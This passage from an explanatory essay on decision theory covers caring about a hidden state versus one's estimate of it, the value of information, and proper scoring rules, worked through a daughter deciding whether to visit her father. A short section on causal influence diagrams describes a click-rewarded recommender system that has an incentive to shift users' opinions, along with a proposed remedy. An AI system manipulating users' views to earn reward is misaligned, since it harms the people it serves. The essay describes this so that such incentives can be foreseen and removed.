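# Caring about the true value of a hidden variable when all one has is an estimate of it

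## What does it mean to care about something you can only estimate?

A hidden variable, or latent state, is a fact about the world that a person never observes directly and has to infer from signals. Examples include how another person is really doing, the honesty of a business partner, the pain of an animal and the number of fish in the sea. People often care a good deal about such facts but can act only on estimates of them. Economists and decision theorists have worked out what a better estimate is worth to someone with a decision to make. Philosophers have asked whether such a person wants the fact to be as they hope, wants to know the truth about it, or merely wants to be able to think that all is well. Different things satisfy these wants, although in ordinary life they are usually satisfied together, since someone who correctly believes that their father is well has a father who is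 well.

Whether a fact is hidden depends on the observer. A patient's fever is hidden from a daughter abroad but hardly hidden from the nurse with the thermometer. *Latent variable theory* (2008), a paper on statistical modelling, makes the same distinction. It defines a variable as observed when one can infer it from the data with certainty, and as latent when the inference is prone to error.

### Estimates and preferences

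A signal is something a person can observe, such as a cough or a laboratory result, whose probability depends on the hidden variable. An estimate is the set of probabilities the person assigns to the variable's possible values given the evidence so far, or the average those probabilities imply. The average need not be a value the variable can take. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, for example, the average for a fair coin is 0.5. Economists use the word "belief" in much this sense. In *Thoughts and Players*, Molnar and Loewenstein define beliefs as subjective probabilities of, or expectations about, outcomes and states of the world. They point out that beliefs in this sense have a benchmark outside the believer, which a taste for coffee does not.

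Philosophers call a probability of this kind a credence. It runs from 0, for certainty that a claim is false, to 1, for certainty that it is true. Bayesian updating is a rule for changing credences in response to evidence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks it into steps. A person first assigns a credence of zero to every possibility that the evidence rules out. She then multiplies her credences in the remaining possibilities by a common factor, so that they again sum to 1. Her credence in any broader claim is the sum of her credences in the possibilities in which it is true. Updating preserves ratios, so if she thought one surviving possibility twice as likely as another, she still does afterwards. Her final credences therefore depend on her initial credences as well as on the evidence.

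Utility is a number that represents how much someone prefers an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example of how one might measure it. A traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. This equals the lottery's expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability. According to expected utility theory, a person should prefer the option with the greatest expected utility. This remains the prevailing account of how to pursue one's ends under uncertainty, though it has rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite value, incommensurable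 goods, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion as the phenomena that prompted them.

The theory leaves open what those ends are. To want something intrinsically is to want it for itself, and to want it instrumentally is to want it for what it leads to. A want can be both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child's welfare partly for the child's own sake and partly because he would lose sleep if the child were doing poorly. One can tell the two apart by repeatedly asking "What's good about that?", as an imaginary questioner does in the same encyclopedia's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002). Helping people is good, one might answer, because it is good that they have what they need, and perhaps that is good because it pleases them. Eventually one can only answer, "It just is." Moral philosophers ask this question to find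 out what is good, but it works equally well for finding out what a particular person wants, which is how it is used here.

### Ana and her father

Suppose Ana's father lives abroad, and she thinks the probability that he is unwell is 0.3. If he is well, his wellbeing is 100 whether or not she visits. If he is unwell, it is 60 with a visit and 0 without one. A visit has a downside of 30 for Ana, counting money, leave and trouble. She can phone him before she decides. The probability that he sounds bad on the phone is 0.8 if he is unwell and 0.1 if he is well, because some sick men hide how they feel and a healthy man may have just woken up.

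We can subtract Ana's 30 from her father's 60 only if both numbers are on the same scale, and utility theory alone doesn't give two people a common scale. The numbers are best read as the weights Ana gives to her father's wellbeing and to her own trouble.

Before the call, there are four possibilities, because Ana's father may be well or unwell and may sound bad or fine in either case. If he sounds bad, Ana rules out the two in which he sounds fine and rescales the probabilities of the other two so that they sum to one. Illness then seems more likely to her than it did before the call, but she can't be sure of it, because he may be healthy and have just woken up.

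### Four things Ana may care about

Let s be the hidden state, with s = 1 if the father is unwell and s = 0 if he is well. Let v be the visit, with v = 1 if Ana goes and v = 0 if she stays home. Let W be his wellbeing, and let p be Ana's final probability that he is unwell, given whatever evidence she has by then.

Ana has a concern for the state if she wants her father to be well, whether or not she finds out. Less the cost of the trip, her utility is

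U(state) = W − 30v.

Ana's desire is satisfied if her father is well or, failing that, as well as a visit can make him. Her estimate p is not part of that condition. This fits the ordinary philosophical account of desire. *Desire's Own Reasons* says that a desire for x is satisfied simply if x obtains, which can happen without anyone being told. Even a theory that builds desire out of pleasure can distinguish between a desire being satisfied and merely seeming to be. On the simple version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming to be so. If Ana's father is sick but sends a cheerful letter, it will then please her but leave her desire unsatisfied.

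A concern for the state may still be selfish. Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, suggests that desires differ in their "targets", the people for whose sake one has them, as well as in their objects. A parent who wants a child to win an award may want this for the child's sake or for the parent's own. Ana too might want her father to be well for his sake or for hers, and his being well would satisfy either desire.

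A concern for fit is a wish that one's action suit the hidden variable, whatever its value. People who want to carry an umbrella only on wet days have it, and they need not mind whether it rains. For Ana the suitable action is to visit if her father is unwell and to stay at home if he is well, so that v should equal s:

U(fit) = 0 if v = s, and −30 if v ≠ s.

The 30 is what she loses by taking the worse of the two actions. A needless trip wastes 30, while skipping a needed trip saves that 30 but forgoes 60 of her father's wellbeing, for a net loss of 30. The two losses are equal only because of the numbers chosen here. Here are the two concerns side by side.

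| Father | Ana | Concern for the state | Concern for fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwell | Visits | 30 | 0 |
| Unwell | Stays at home | 0 | −30 |
| Well | Visits | 70 | −30 |
| Well | Stays at home | 100 | 0 |

Whether Ana's father is ill or well, the worse action scores 30 less than the better one in both columns. Since her visit does not affect whether he is ill to begin with, she should make the same choice under either concern, however likely she thinks illness is. The concerns differ in whether his being ill matters in itself. With a concern for the state, the best possible outcome is 100 if he is well and 30 if he is ill, whereas with a concern for fit alone, visiting him when he is sick is as good as leaving him in peace when he is healthy.

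Ana has a concern for accuracy if she wants her estimate to be close to the truth for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way of making this precise: treat a credence as an estimate of a claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and count the credence as more accurate the closer it comes. Using squared distance as the measure of closeness, which is a common choice and not the only one, gives

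U(accuracy) = −(s − p)².

This is 0 when Ana is certain of the truth and −1 when she is certain of a falsehood. Bad news satisfies her as much as good news if it is true. Someone who wonders what became of an old schoolfriend, without intending to get in touch, has this kind of concern.

Concern for accuracy is easily confused with the much more common wish to be right because being right is useful. In the conventional economic picture that Molnar and Loewenstein describe, people want accurate beliefs only because these lead to better decisions, and so to further ends such as a well-judged visit. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, discusses the pragmatic and epistemic value of information in separate chapters. Most philosophers assume that true belief is useful and argue over whether it has any other value. However, *True Belief is not Instrumentally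 Valuable* (2010) denies that it is useful, on the ground that beliefs have truthlike properties besides truth. Whether true belief is useful doesn't settle whether Ana, with no decision left to make, would still like to know.

Last, there is the concern for the estimate, the wish to believe that the hidden variable has a good value:

U(estimate) = 100(1 − p).

Ana's satisfaction now doesn't depend on s. She would be satisfied if she were sure that her father is well, even if she were wrong. Economists allow for this possibility when they treat beliefs as a direct source of pleasure and pain. A belief can also have effects of its own, apart from the fact it concerns. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of placebo studies in which one group of smokers gets cigarettes with nicotine and another gets cigarettes without, while the researchers tell half of each group that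 theirs contain nicotine and the other half that they do not. Believing that they were getting nicotine reduced smokers' cravings more than actually getting it. This result shows how researchers can vary belief and fact separately to find out which one causes an effect, though it does not show that people want the belief for itself.

Few people have just one of these concerns. A father who wants his child to thrive, and also wants to sleep at night, has a concern for the state and something close to a concern for the estimate. We could represent his concerns as a weighted sum. We can find out which concerns Ana has by asking why she wants to phone, then asking why that reason matters to her. If she says "I just want to know" and has no further reason, she cares about accuracy. "So that I can stop worrying" suggests a concern for the estimate. "So that I know whether to go" suggests a concern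 for fit, but we can still ask why she wants to get that decision right. Most daughters would answer by talking about their father, which suggests a concern for the state.

### When the truth matters only as a means

Suppose for a moment that Ana does not care in itself how her father is. His true condition can still matter to her.

One reason the truth matters to Ana is that her action has to suit it. She decides based on p, but the outcome depends on the true state. If she flies out on a strong suspicion and finds him digging the garden, she has spent her 30 for nothing, however reasonable the suspicion was. The truth matters here because it determines which action is better, so it stops mattering when the same action is better in every state or when only one action is available. If no flights are running and Ana cares only about whether her action suits the truth, she has no further use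 for the facts.

The other reason is that her father's true condition affects what Ana will later believe. How he sounds on the phone depends on his actual health, not on what she believes about it. The chance of a bad-sounding call is 0.1 if he is well and 0.8 if he is ill. So a daughter who wanted only to believe her father was well would still have some reason to hope that he was, and even to pay for his doctor, since healthy fathers make reassuring calls more often. But she would value his health only for the reassurance, and would be just as happy to get that from another source.

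Wanting the father to be well differs from caring about fit or about the estimate. Suppose Ana can't visit him and will never again hear from him or about him. His condition can no longer make her choices better or worse, or change what she believes, so neither a concern for fit nor a concern for the estimate gives her a reason to prefer that he be well. A concern for the state gives her the same reason as before. Such preferences are ordinary. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on what an artificial agent should pursue on a person's behalf, gives the example of someone who went missing ten years ago. One may want that person to live out a happy life without ever learning whether it happened.

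Ana's preference can be a desire even when she is cut off and cannot act on it. The most widely held theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that desires are dispositions to act. In the more careful version, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. Some defenders of the theory would say that Ana has only a wish, because she believes nothing she can do is likely to help. But a disposition can exist without an occasion to show itself. Suppose Ana knows for certain that her father is ill, has a flight available, and is offered a free cure for him. If she cares only about fit, she has no reason to accept, because she can do the suitable thing whether he is sick or healthy. If she wants him to be well, she will accept the cure, even on condition that she never learns whether it worked.

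## What is knowing the true value worth?

Suppose Ana cares about the state and must decide whether to visit her father before she has any news of him. If she stays at home, she has a 0.7 chance of 100 and a 0.3 chance of 0, for an expected utility of 70. If she visits, she gets 70 if he is well and 30 if he is ill, for an expected utility of 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58, so she should stay at home.

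Suppose that a doctor who is never wrong will tell her whether her father is ill before she decides. If he is well, she stays and gets 100. If he is ill, she goes and gets 30. Before she hears the report, her expected utility is therefore 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 30 = 79, so the report is worth 79 − 70 = 9 to her. Economists call this the value of information, which is the expected utility of choosing after observing a signal minus the expected utility of choosing without it. All of the 9 comes from the possibility that her father is ill, because if he is well she would have stayed anyway. If he is ill, the report raises her utility from 0 to 30, and 0.3 × 30 = 9.

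The phone call is a weaker signal. He is ill and sounds bad with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and is well but sounds bad with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. These two cases contribute 0.24 × 30 + 0.07 × 70 = 12.1 to the expected utility of visiting. The table gives the corresponding sum for each action and each kind of call.

| | He sounds bad | He sounds fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | 12.1 | 45.9 | 58 |
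| Stay at home | 7 | 63 | 70 |

If Ana doesn't call, she has to choose one row, and the better row gives her 70. If she calls, she can choose the larger number in each column, visiting if he sounds bad and staying if he sounds fine. This gives her 12.1 + 63 = 75.1, so the call is worth 5.1.

The call could still leave her worse off than not calling. There is a 0.24 probability that it makes her go to her father when he needs her, a gain of 30, and a 0.07 probability that it makes her go when he had just woken up, a loss of 30. The call is worth making because the gain is more likely than the loss.

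### Why free information cannot lower expected utility

The reasoning behind Ana's table works for any number of actions, states and signals. Let the H's be the possible states, the E's the possible signals, and u(j, i) the utility of action j in state i. The entry in row j and column k of the table is

f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) u(j, i).

The proof has four steps.

1. Someone who chooses without the signal takes the same action whatever the signal would have been. The best she can do is the largest row total. Call the action in that row j*.
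2. Someone who chooses after the signal can take a different action for each signal. Having seen signal k, she does best by taking the action with the largest entry in column k.
3. The largest entry in a column is at least as large as the entry for j* in that column, since j* is one of the actions she could take.
4. Adding up the columns, the sum of the largest entries is at least as large as the row total for j*.

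The two sums are equal only if j* is a best action in every column, in which case the signal could not have improved her choice. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the signal to a federal system. A government that wants to maximise its citizens' total after-tax income will do at least as well if it can choose a different tax regime for each US state as it will if it must choose one for the whole country.

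Philosophers came to this theorem through a puzzle about evidence. In 1957 A. J. Ayer imagined someone betting on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning relative to the fact that the champion jockey will ride him, and another relative to everything the bettor knows. Ayer asked why the bettor should use the probability based on more evidence if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that the statistician I. J. Good replied with the proof above in a three-page note in 1967. Good treated consulting evidence one already has as another free observation. L. J. Savage had proved the theorem in 1954, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931.

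Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, had got there before any of them. His proof, in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, which did not appear in print until 1990, takes a different route. He considers how well a person can expect to do as a function of the probability p she gives to some claim, assuming that she always takes the best action for that p. For Ana this function is

V(p) = the larger of 100 − 100p (stay) and 70 − 40p (visit).

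V bends upward at p = 0.5, where the two lines cross, so it is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. After the call, Ana's probability of illness will be about 0.77 if he sounds bad and 0.09 if he sounds fine. Weighted by the chances of each kind of call, these average to the 0.3 she started with. At p = 0.3, the straight line between the graph's points at 0.09 and 0.77 has a height of 75.1, while the graph has a height of 70. The difference of 5.1 is the value of the call.

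In Ramsey's set-up a person can adjust her action by degrees, so she gains from any evidence that would change her probability at all. Ana can only go or stay, so relevant evidence may be worth nothing to her. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove that information has zero value exactly when some action that was best beforehand is certain to remain best afterwards. For Ana, staying is best as long as p is no more than 0.5. She would learn something about her father from news that could at most raise her probability of illness from 0.3 to 0.45, but it wouldn't help her decide whether to go. The doctor's report would be worth most to her, 15 instead of 9, if she started at 0.5.

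### What the theorem assumes

Good's proof is valid, so anyone who thinks that free information can do harm has to reject one of its assumptions. The information must be free in time and lost opportunities as well as money. The person must know that she will update her probabilities by the Bayesian rule and then maximise expected utility. In every case, she must get exactly one of the possible signals. Getting the information must not change the facts her success depends on, or how good each action is given those facts.

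The last assumption is the easiest to break. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and can first find out who the novel's villain is. She prefers the novel only for its suspense, so she is better off not finding out. Ana's case would be similar if a call from abroad frightened her father, or if she would rather keep hoping than know.

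Schwarz also gives an example in which you have no aversion to knowing anything. You must take a black box or a white box, and you may first look out of the window to see if it is raining. If a reliable predictor expected you to look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she expected you not to look, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. You think the two predictions are equally likely. Without looking, you take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. Whatever the weather, the act of looking makes you confident that she expected it, so you take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents on average by your estimate before looking. Schwarz concludes that you should not look, assuming that you should judge an act by what it causes.

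Ahmed and Salow object instead to the assumption about signals. Imagine a clock with a single hand, no markings and sixty possible positions. At a glance you can place the hand only to within one position on either side, so if it points to 53, you learn that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these numbers are even, so your evidence favours "even" although the true number is odd. The evidence favours the wrong answer in the same way at every other position. Suppose a bet on either answer costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Before looking you would decline both bets, but after looking you would buy the one that loses. The proof does not apply because the possible pieces of evidence overlap and you can't tell which of them you have. Whether glancing at a clock really works like this is controversial, as Ahmed and Salow acknowledge.

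I think the theorem still holds in cases like Ana's, where the call has two clearly different results and doesn't affect the father's health. Some of the theorem's assumptions are also stronger than necessary. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's result to people who shift their probabilities without learning anything for certain, as one might after glimpsing something in poor light.

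### Comparing one signal with another

Under these assumptions, free information never has negative value, but some signals are worth more than others. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proposed a strict criterion for comparing them. One signal is more informative than another if every person would do at least as well with it, whatever her initial probabilities and whatever decision she faces. He proved that this holds exactly when the less informative signal is a garbled version of the other, meaning it could be produced by adding noise to the more informative one.

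For example, suppose a bad phone line makes Ana mistake a bad-sounding voice for a fine one, or the reverse, one time in five, regardless of her father's health. The call is then worth about 0.7 to her instead of 5.1. For any person and any decision, the clear line is at least as useful as the noisy one.

Many pairs of signals have no such ranking, because which one is better depends on the decision, even when the hidden variable is the same. Suppose Ana could instead rely on a neighbour who always raises the alarm when her father is ill, but also raises it half the time when he is well. An alarm raises her probability that he is ill from 0.3 to 0.46, which is not enough to make her travel, so the neighbour is worth nothing to her and the phone call is worth 5.1. If a trip cost her 5 instead of 30, she would plan to go. She would still go if he sounded fine on the phone, because enough doubt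 would remain, so the call would be worth nothing. But if the neighbour stayed silent, she would know her father was well and could skip the trip, which makes the neighbour worth 1.75.

### Caring about a state and wanting to know it

To see which part of Ana's concern makes knowledge useful, we can split her utility into three parts:

U(action, state) = f(state) + g(action) + h(action, state).

With s = 1 if her father is ill and v = 1 if she visits, her utility becomes

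U = 100(1 − s) − 30v + 60sv.

Here f = 100(1 − s) is the utility she gets from her father's health if she stays at home, g = −30v is the utility she loses by making the trip, and h = 60sv is the good a visit does him, which depends on his being ill.

Before the call, f has an expected value of 70. Afterwards this will be about 23 if Ana's father sounds bad and 91 if he sounds fine, but the average weighted by probability is still 70, and nothing Ana decides affects f. So f adds 70 to her expected utility whether she calls or not, and it cancels out when we subtract her expected utility without the call from her expected utility with it. The trip costs the same whether her father is ill or well, so she needs no information about him to take g into account. Only h can make the best action depend on the state. When h is zero, the action with the highest g is best in every state, so knowing the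 state is worth nothing.

The split needs a fixed starting point, which here is staying at home with a healthy father. Without one, we could call all of Ana's utility h and set the other two parts to zero. A large h doesn't guarantee that information is valuable. If the trip itself lowered Ana's utility by 70 units, she would never go, so knowing whether a visit would do 60 units of good would not help her.

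Suppose visits did her father no good, perhaps because he is unconscious in intensive care. Then h is zero, and Ana should stay at home whatever she believes. Knowing his condition is worth 0 to her, even though 100 units of her utility depend on it. If she still phones the ward every hour, she must want something besides his being well, or have another decision in mind that we left out.

A daughter who cares only about fit scores 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. Without news, she stays at home and has an expected score of 0.7. With full knowledge she is certain to score 1, so knowing is worth 0.3. The phone call would raise her expected score to 0.87, so it is worth 0.17. She values knowing about her father's health but doesn't mind whether he is ill. A bookmaker's interest in a horse's fitness may be much the same.

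Someone can therefore care about a state without valuing knowledge of it, and vice versa. We also cannot tell the two daughters apart by how much each values news. If we again score a mismatch as −30 and a match as 0, full knowledge is worth 9 and the call is worth 5.1, the same as for the daughter who wants her father to be well. The two utility functions differ by 100 − 70s, which depends only on the father's health and so belongs to f.

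### What makes information more valuable

This agreement holds beyond Ana's numbers. Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, asks when one person values information more than another, meaning that she values every possible signal at least as much, whatever probabilities they both start from. She does if and only if her V minus the other person's is convex, where V is the function that gives the best expected utility a person can get at each probability.

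By this result, two people value every signal equally, from every starting point, only if the difference between their V's is convex whichever way we subtract. The difference must then be a straight line in p (or a flat surface, if there are more than two states), which makes it the expected value of some quantity that depends only on the state. So people who differ only in f always agree on the value of information, and if two people always agree on it, the utilities they can expect differ only by the expected value of such a quantity. The amount Ana would pay to learn about her father is therefore evidence of what she could do with the news, but not of how much she cares about his health.

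Having more options can make information less useful. Whitmeyer gives the example of a doctor treating an injured hand, which may be sprained, broken, or broken with the bone displaced. At first the doctor can only apply a cast or do nothing. If an insurer starts to cover surgery, which is best only when she is confident that the bone is displaced, information is at least as valuable to her as before, and sometimes more so. If the insurer instead covers gentle exercises, which are tolerable in every case, a doctor who was torn between the cast and doing nothing has a safe compromise, and small pieces of evidence that would have settled her choice before are now worthless.

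Ana has a similar compromise if she can pay a carer to look in. Suppose this costs her 5 and gives her father 33 units of wellbeing if he is ill. Hiring the carer without news has an expected utility of 74.9, and full knowledge still gives 79, so the value of knowing drops from 9 to 4.1. The value of the phone call drops from 5.1 to about 1.5. But if Ana had started with a probability of illness of 0.1, the option of a carer would have raised the call's value from 0 to about 1.8, because a bad-sounding call would have been enough to make her hire the carer but not to make her fly out.

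Adding a second decision can never make information less valuable if the payoff of each decision doesn't depend on the other. *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility* (De Lara, 2025) gives the example of a diner choosing a starter in an unfamiliar restaurant. Letting the diner order a dessert instead of a starter may raise or lower the value of knowing how good the kitchen is, but letting the diner have both can't lower it if the pleasure of one doesn't depend on the other, because the same knowledge now helps with two choices. If Ana also has to decide whether to cancel her father's walking holiday, and the two decisions don't affect each other, the value of the call for the holiday is added to its value for the visit.

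Surprisingly, the converse also holds, according to *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026). Whenever one decision problem makes all information more valuable than a second does, the first is equivalent to the second with a separate, parallel decision added and the two utilities summed. The proof starts from Whitmeyer's condition, which is that the difference between the two V's is convex. A convex difference is the V of some decision problem, and this is the problem to add. The problems are equivalent in the sense that a person could expect the same best utility from either at every probability. Their lists of actions may be quite different, so a doctor who has gained the option of surgery need not experience it as a second decision.

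### Wanting to know a variable and wanting to control it

A daughter may have a use for a cure for her father even if she has no use for information about him. Computer scientists have worked out how to distinguish these two uses with a diagram of what causes what, mostly to predict how AI systems will behave. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, in which nodes stand for a decision, utilities and other variables, and arrows show which affect which. An arrow into the decision means that the agent observes that variable before choosing. In Ana's diagram, her father's illness affects how he sounds on the phone, which she hears before she decides. His illness and whether she visits both affect his wellbeing, and her utility depends on his wellbeing and the cost of the visit.

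A variable has value of information if adding an arrow from it to the decision raises the best achievable expected utility. If Ana has already phoned, adding an arrow from her father's illness raises her expected utility from 75.1 to 79. The test applies only to variables that the decision doesn't affect, because nobody can observe the result of a choice before making it.

We can often rule out value of information from the arrows alone. A variable can have it only if the variable still carries information about some utility that the decision affects, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. Everitt and colleagues describe a program that predicts applicants' university grades. In their example, the high school a student attended affects the grade, but gender affects neither the grade nor the choice of school, so the program can predict better by knowing the school but not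 by knowing gender. Utility that the decision cannot affect doesn't count in this test. If we draw Ana's f as a separate utility node, with an arrow from her father's illness and none from her visit, then f has no bearing on whether she should find out about the illness, however large f is.

A variable has value of control if the agent could do better by setting it. Ana would benefit from being able to make her father well, but her visit comes too late to affect whether he is ill. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a narrower notion, an instrumental control incentive, which requires the decision to affect the agent's utility through the variable. In the diagram, a path of arrows must run from the decision through the variable to a utility. Ana has such an incentive for her father's wellbeing but not for his illness. An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence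 Diagrams. Part I* (2019), justifies the restriction on the grounds that an incentive should help predict what an agent will do, and an agent can't act on a variable it can't influence.

The difference matters for a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Its posts can change a user's opinions, and those opinions affect what the user clicks on, so the system has an incentive to change them. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The user's later opinions then have no path to the reward, so the system has no incentive to influence them. Such diagrams show where an incentive can arise but not how strong it is, so Ana's diagram would be the same whether her trip cost 30 or 70.

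A person may also value controlling a variable only because control would make the variable a better signal. Ana doesn't care how her father sounds. But if she could arrange for him to sound bad exactly when he was ill, her expected utility after the call would rise from 75.1 to 79, so the arrangement would be worth 3.9 to her.

For the same reason, valuing control doesn't by itself show that someone cares about the state. The daughter who wants only to respond fittingly would also gain from being able to set her father's health, since she could then be certain of a match and get 1 instead of 0.7. She would be equally satisfied making him ill and visiting him or making him healthy and staying at home. The offer of a free cure was a good test of Ana's concerns only because she already knew that her father was ill. Once the daughter who wants only to respond fittingly is sure of learning the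 truth, control adds nothing for her. The daughter who wants her father to be well expects 79 if she will know his condition and 100 if she can also make him healthy, so control is worth another 21 to her.

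## Which errors in an estimate matter?

Ana visits her father if her probability that he is ill exceeds 0.5. Suppose her evidence supports a probability of 0.10, but she carelessly arrives at 0.45. Her estimate is far too high, but she stays at home, as she would have at 0.10, so the error does her no harm. If she arrives at 0.55 instead, she flies out, and loses 30 if he is well. For this decision, an error matters only if it moves her estimate across 0.5.

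How much expected utility she loses through a crossing error depends on the probability her evidence supports. If that probability is p, the expected utilities of staying and visiting differ by 60 times the distance between p and 0.5. Flying out by mistake therefore lowers her expected utility by 3 if the evidence supports 0.45, and by 24 if it supports 0.10. The loss is the same whether she flies out believing 0.55 or 0.95.

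The threshold equals the loss from acting needlessly divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from failing to act when needed. For Ana this is 30/(30 + 30) = 0.5. If the trip cost her 5, she would lose 5 by going needlessly and 55 by missing a trip she needed, so she would go at any probability above 5/60, or about 0.08. Confusing 0.10 with 0.90 would then be harmless because she would go either way, but confusing 0.10 with 0.05 would change her decision.

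### From many decisions to a measure of accuracy

Ana's estimate will probably guide more than one decision. She may have to decide whether to cancel her father's walking holiday, send for a doctor or ask a neighbour to look in, and each has its own threshold. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) suggests valuing a credence by the loss a person can expect from all the decisions she might base on it, before she knows which she will face.

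Take a decision with threshold q, and scale the costs of the two mistakes so that they sum to 1. Acting needlessly then costs q, and failing to act when needed costs 1 − q. Suppose every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and let x be Ana's estimate. If her father is well, she acts needlessly whenever the threshold is below x. If he is ill, she fails to act whenever it is above x. Her expected losses are

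Father well: ∫₀ˣ q dq = x²/2

Father ill: ∫ₓ¹ (1 − q) dq = (1 − x)²/2.

Either way, the loss is half the squared distance between Ana's estimate and the truth. Statisticians call the squared distance the Brier score, and its negative is the formula given earlier for a concern for accuracy. Here the formula follows from Ana's decisions alone, without assuming that she likes being accurate. The distance is squared because an estimate twice as far from the truth is on the wrong side of twice as many thresholds, and the average loss per mistake also doubles.

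The next table compares the two kinds of loss when Ana's father is in fact well. The penalties for the two mistakes sum to 60 in every decision, as they do for the visit, so that both kinds of loss are on the same scale.

| Ana's probability that he is ill | Loss from the visit alone | Average loss over evenly spread thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 6.1 |
| 0.55 | 30 | 9.1 |
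| 0.90 | 30 | 24.3 |

With many possible decisions, every error raises the expected loss. If the evidence supports p and Ana uses x instead, her expected loss rises by (x − p)²/2, again with the two costs summing to 1. This increase is zero only if x equals p, so she expects the lowest loss from using the probability she actually has.

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a penalty to a credence once the truth is known. It is proper if nobody ever expects a different credence to incur a lower penalty than her own, and strictly proper if she expects every other credence to incur a higher one. The Brier score is strictly proper, but some natural formulas are not even proper. Suppose the penalty were the distance between the credence and the truth. With a credence of 0.3, Ana would expect a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, but she would expect only 0.3 from a credence of 0. She would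 therefore expect to do better by being certain that her father was well, although she isn't certain. The penalty from a single decision is proper but not strictly proper, because every credence on the same side of the threshold incurs the same penalty.

Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, connected scoring rules with decisions in order to compare forecasters. In Levinstein's version of the theorem, m(q) is the weight on decisions with threshold q, which is the probability density of facing such a decision multiplied by its expected stakes. The penalties for a credence x are

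g₁(x) = ∫ₓ¹ (1 − q) m(q) dq if the claim is true, and

g₀(x) = ∫₀ˣ q m(q) dq if it is false.

Any such pair is a proper scoring rule, and it is strictly proper if m is positive almost everywhere. The converse also holds, except in some degenerate cases. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) describe every proper scoring rule as a mixture of losses from yes-or-no classifications, each with its own relative weights for false positives and false negatives. Choosing a proper scoring rule therefore amounts to choosing which decisions to give weight to.

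A constant weight gives the Brier score, up to a constant multiple. The weight 1/(q(1 − q)), which is largest near 0 and 1, gives the logarithmic score, whose penalty is −ln x if the claim is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false. This penalty grows without limit as someone approaches certainty in a falsehood. In Levinstein's example, a homeowner who puts the risk of a house fire at 0.01 will pay much more for insurance than one who puts it at 0.0001, so this small difference near 0 matters. Estimates of 0.000001 and 0.0000001 lead to the same behaviour, but the logarithmic score still treats them as different.

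The weights also affect which evidence is worth gathering. Suppose Alice gives her baseball team an even chance of winning tonight. She can either look up who is pitching, which will move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25, or take a one-in-five chance of learning the result and otherwise learn nothing. Looking up the pitcher is better by the Brier score, with an expected penalty of 0.1875 against 0.2, but the gamble is slightly better by the logarithmic score, at about 0.55 against 0.56. If Alice needs near-certainty for most of her decisions, a credence of 0.75 will seldom change what she does.

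People who evaluate forecasting systems face the same choice of weights. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) recommends measures such as the Brier score and the logarithmic score when the harm from mistakes is uncertain or varies from case to case. When the harm is known and fixed, it recommends measures tied to one threshold, such as the share of cases classified correctly. It treats selecting a fixed number of people as a separate case. If a clinic has ten places for the patients most likely to be ill, an error that raises every patient's estimated probability without changing their order does not affect who gets a place.

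Like Good's theorem, Levinstein's derivation doesn't cover a patient whose optimism helps him recover, or a daughter who wants to believe that her father is well.

### Matching an action to a quantity

Many decisions are about how much to do. Suppose Ana pays for her father's home care and wants the number of hours she orders each month, a, to equal the number he needs, θ. Let her loss be (a − θ)², so that being ten hours out is four times as bad as being five hours out. This is a graded version of the concern for fit. If her estimate of θ has mean m and variance V, where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean, her expected loss is

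E[(a − θ)²] = (a − m)² + V.

This follows from writing a − θ as (a − m) + (m − θ) and squaring it. The cross term averages to zero because m − θ does. The average of (m − θ)² is the variance V, which Ana's order doesn't affect. She can make (a − m)² zero by ordering m hours, her mean estimate, so that is her best action, and her average loss is then V.

Say she starts with a mean of 40 hours and a variance of 100, which is a standard deviation of 10 hours. A nurse then assesses her father, with an error whose variance is 50. If both uncertainties follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution and the nurse's error is independent of the father's needs, the reciprocals of the variances add up:

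1/100 + 1/50 = 3/100, so the remaining variance is 100/3 ≈ 33.3.

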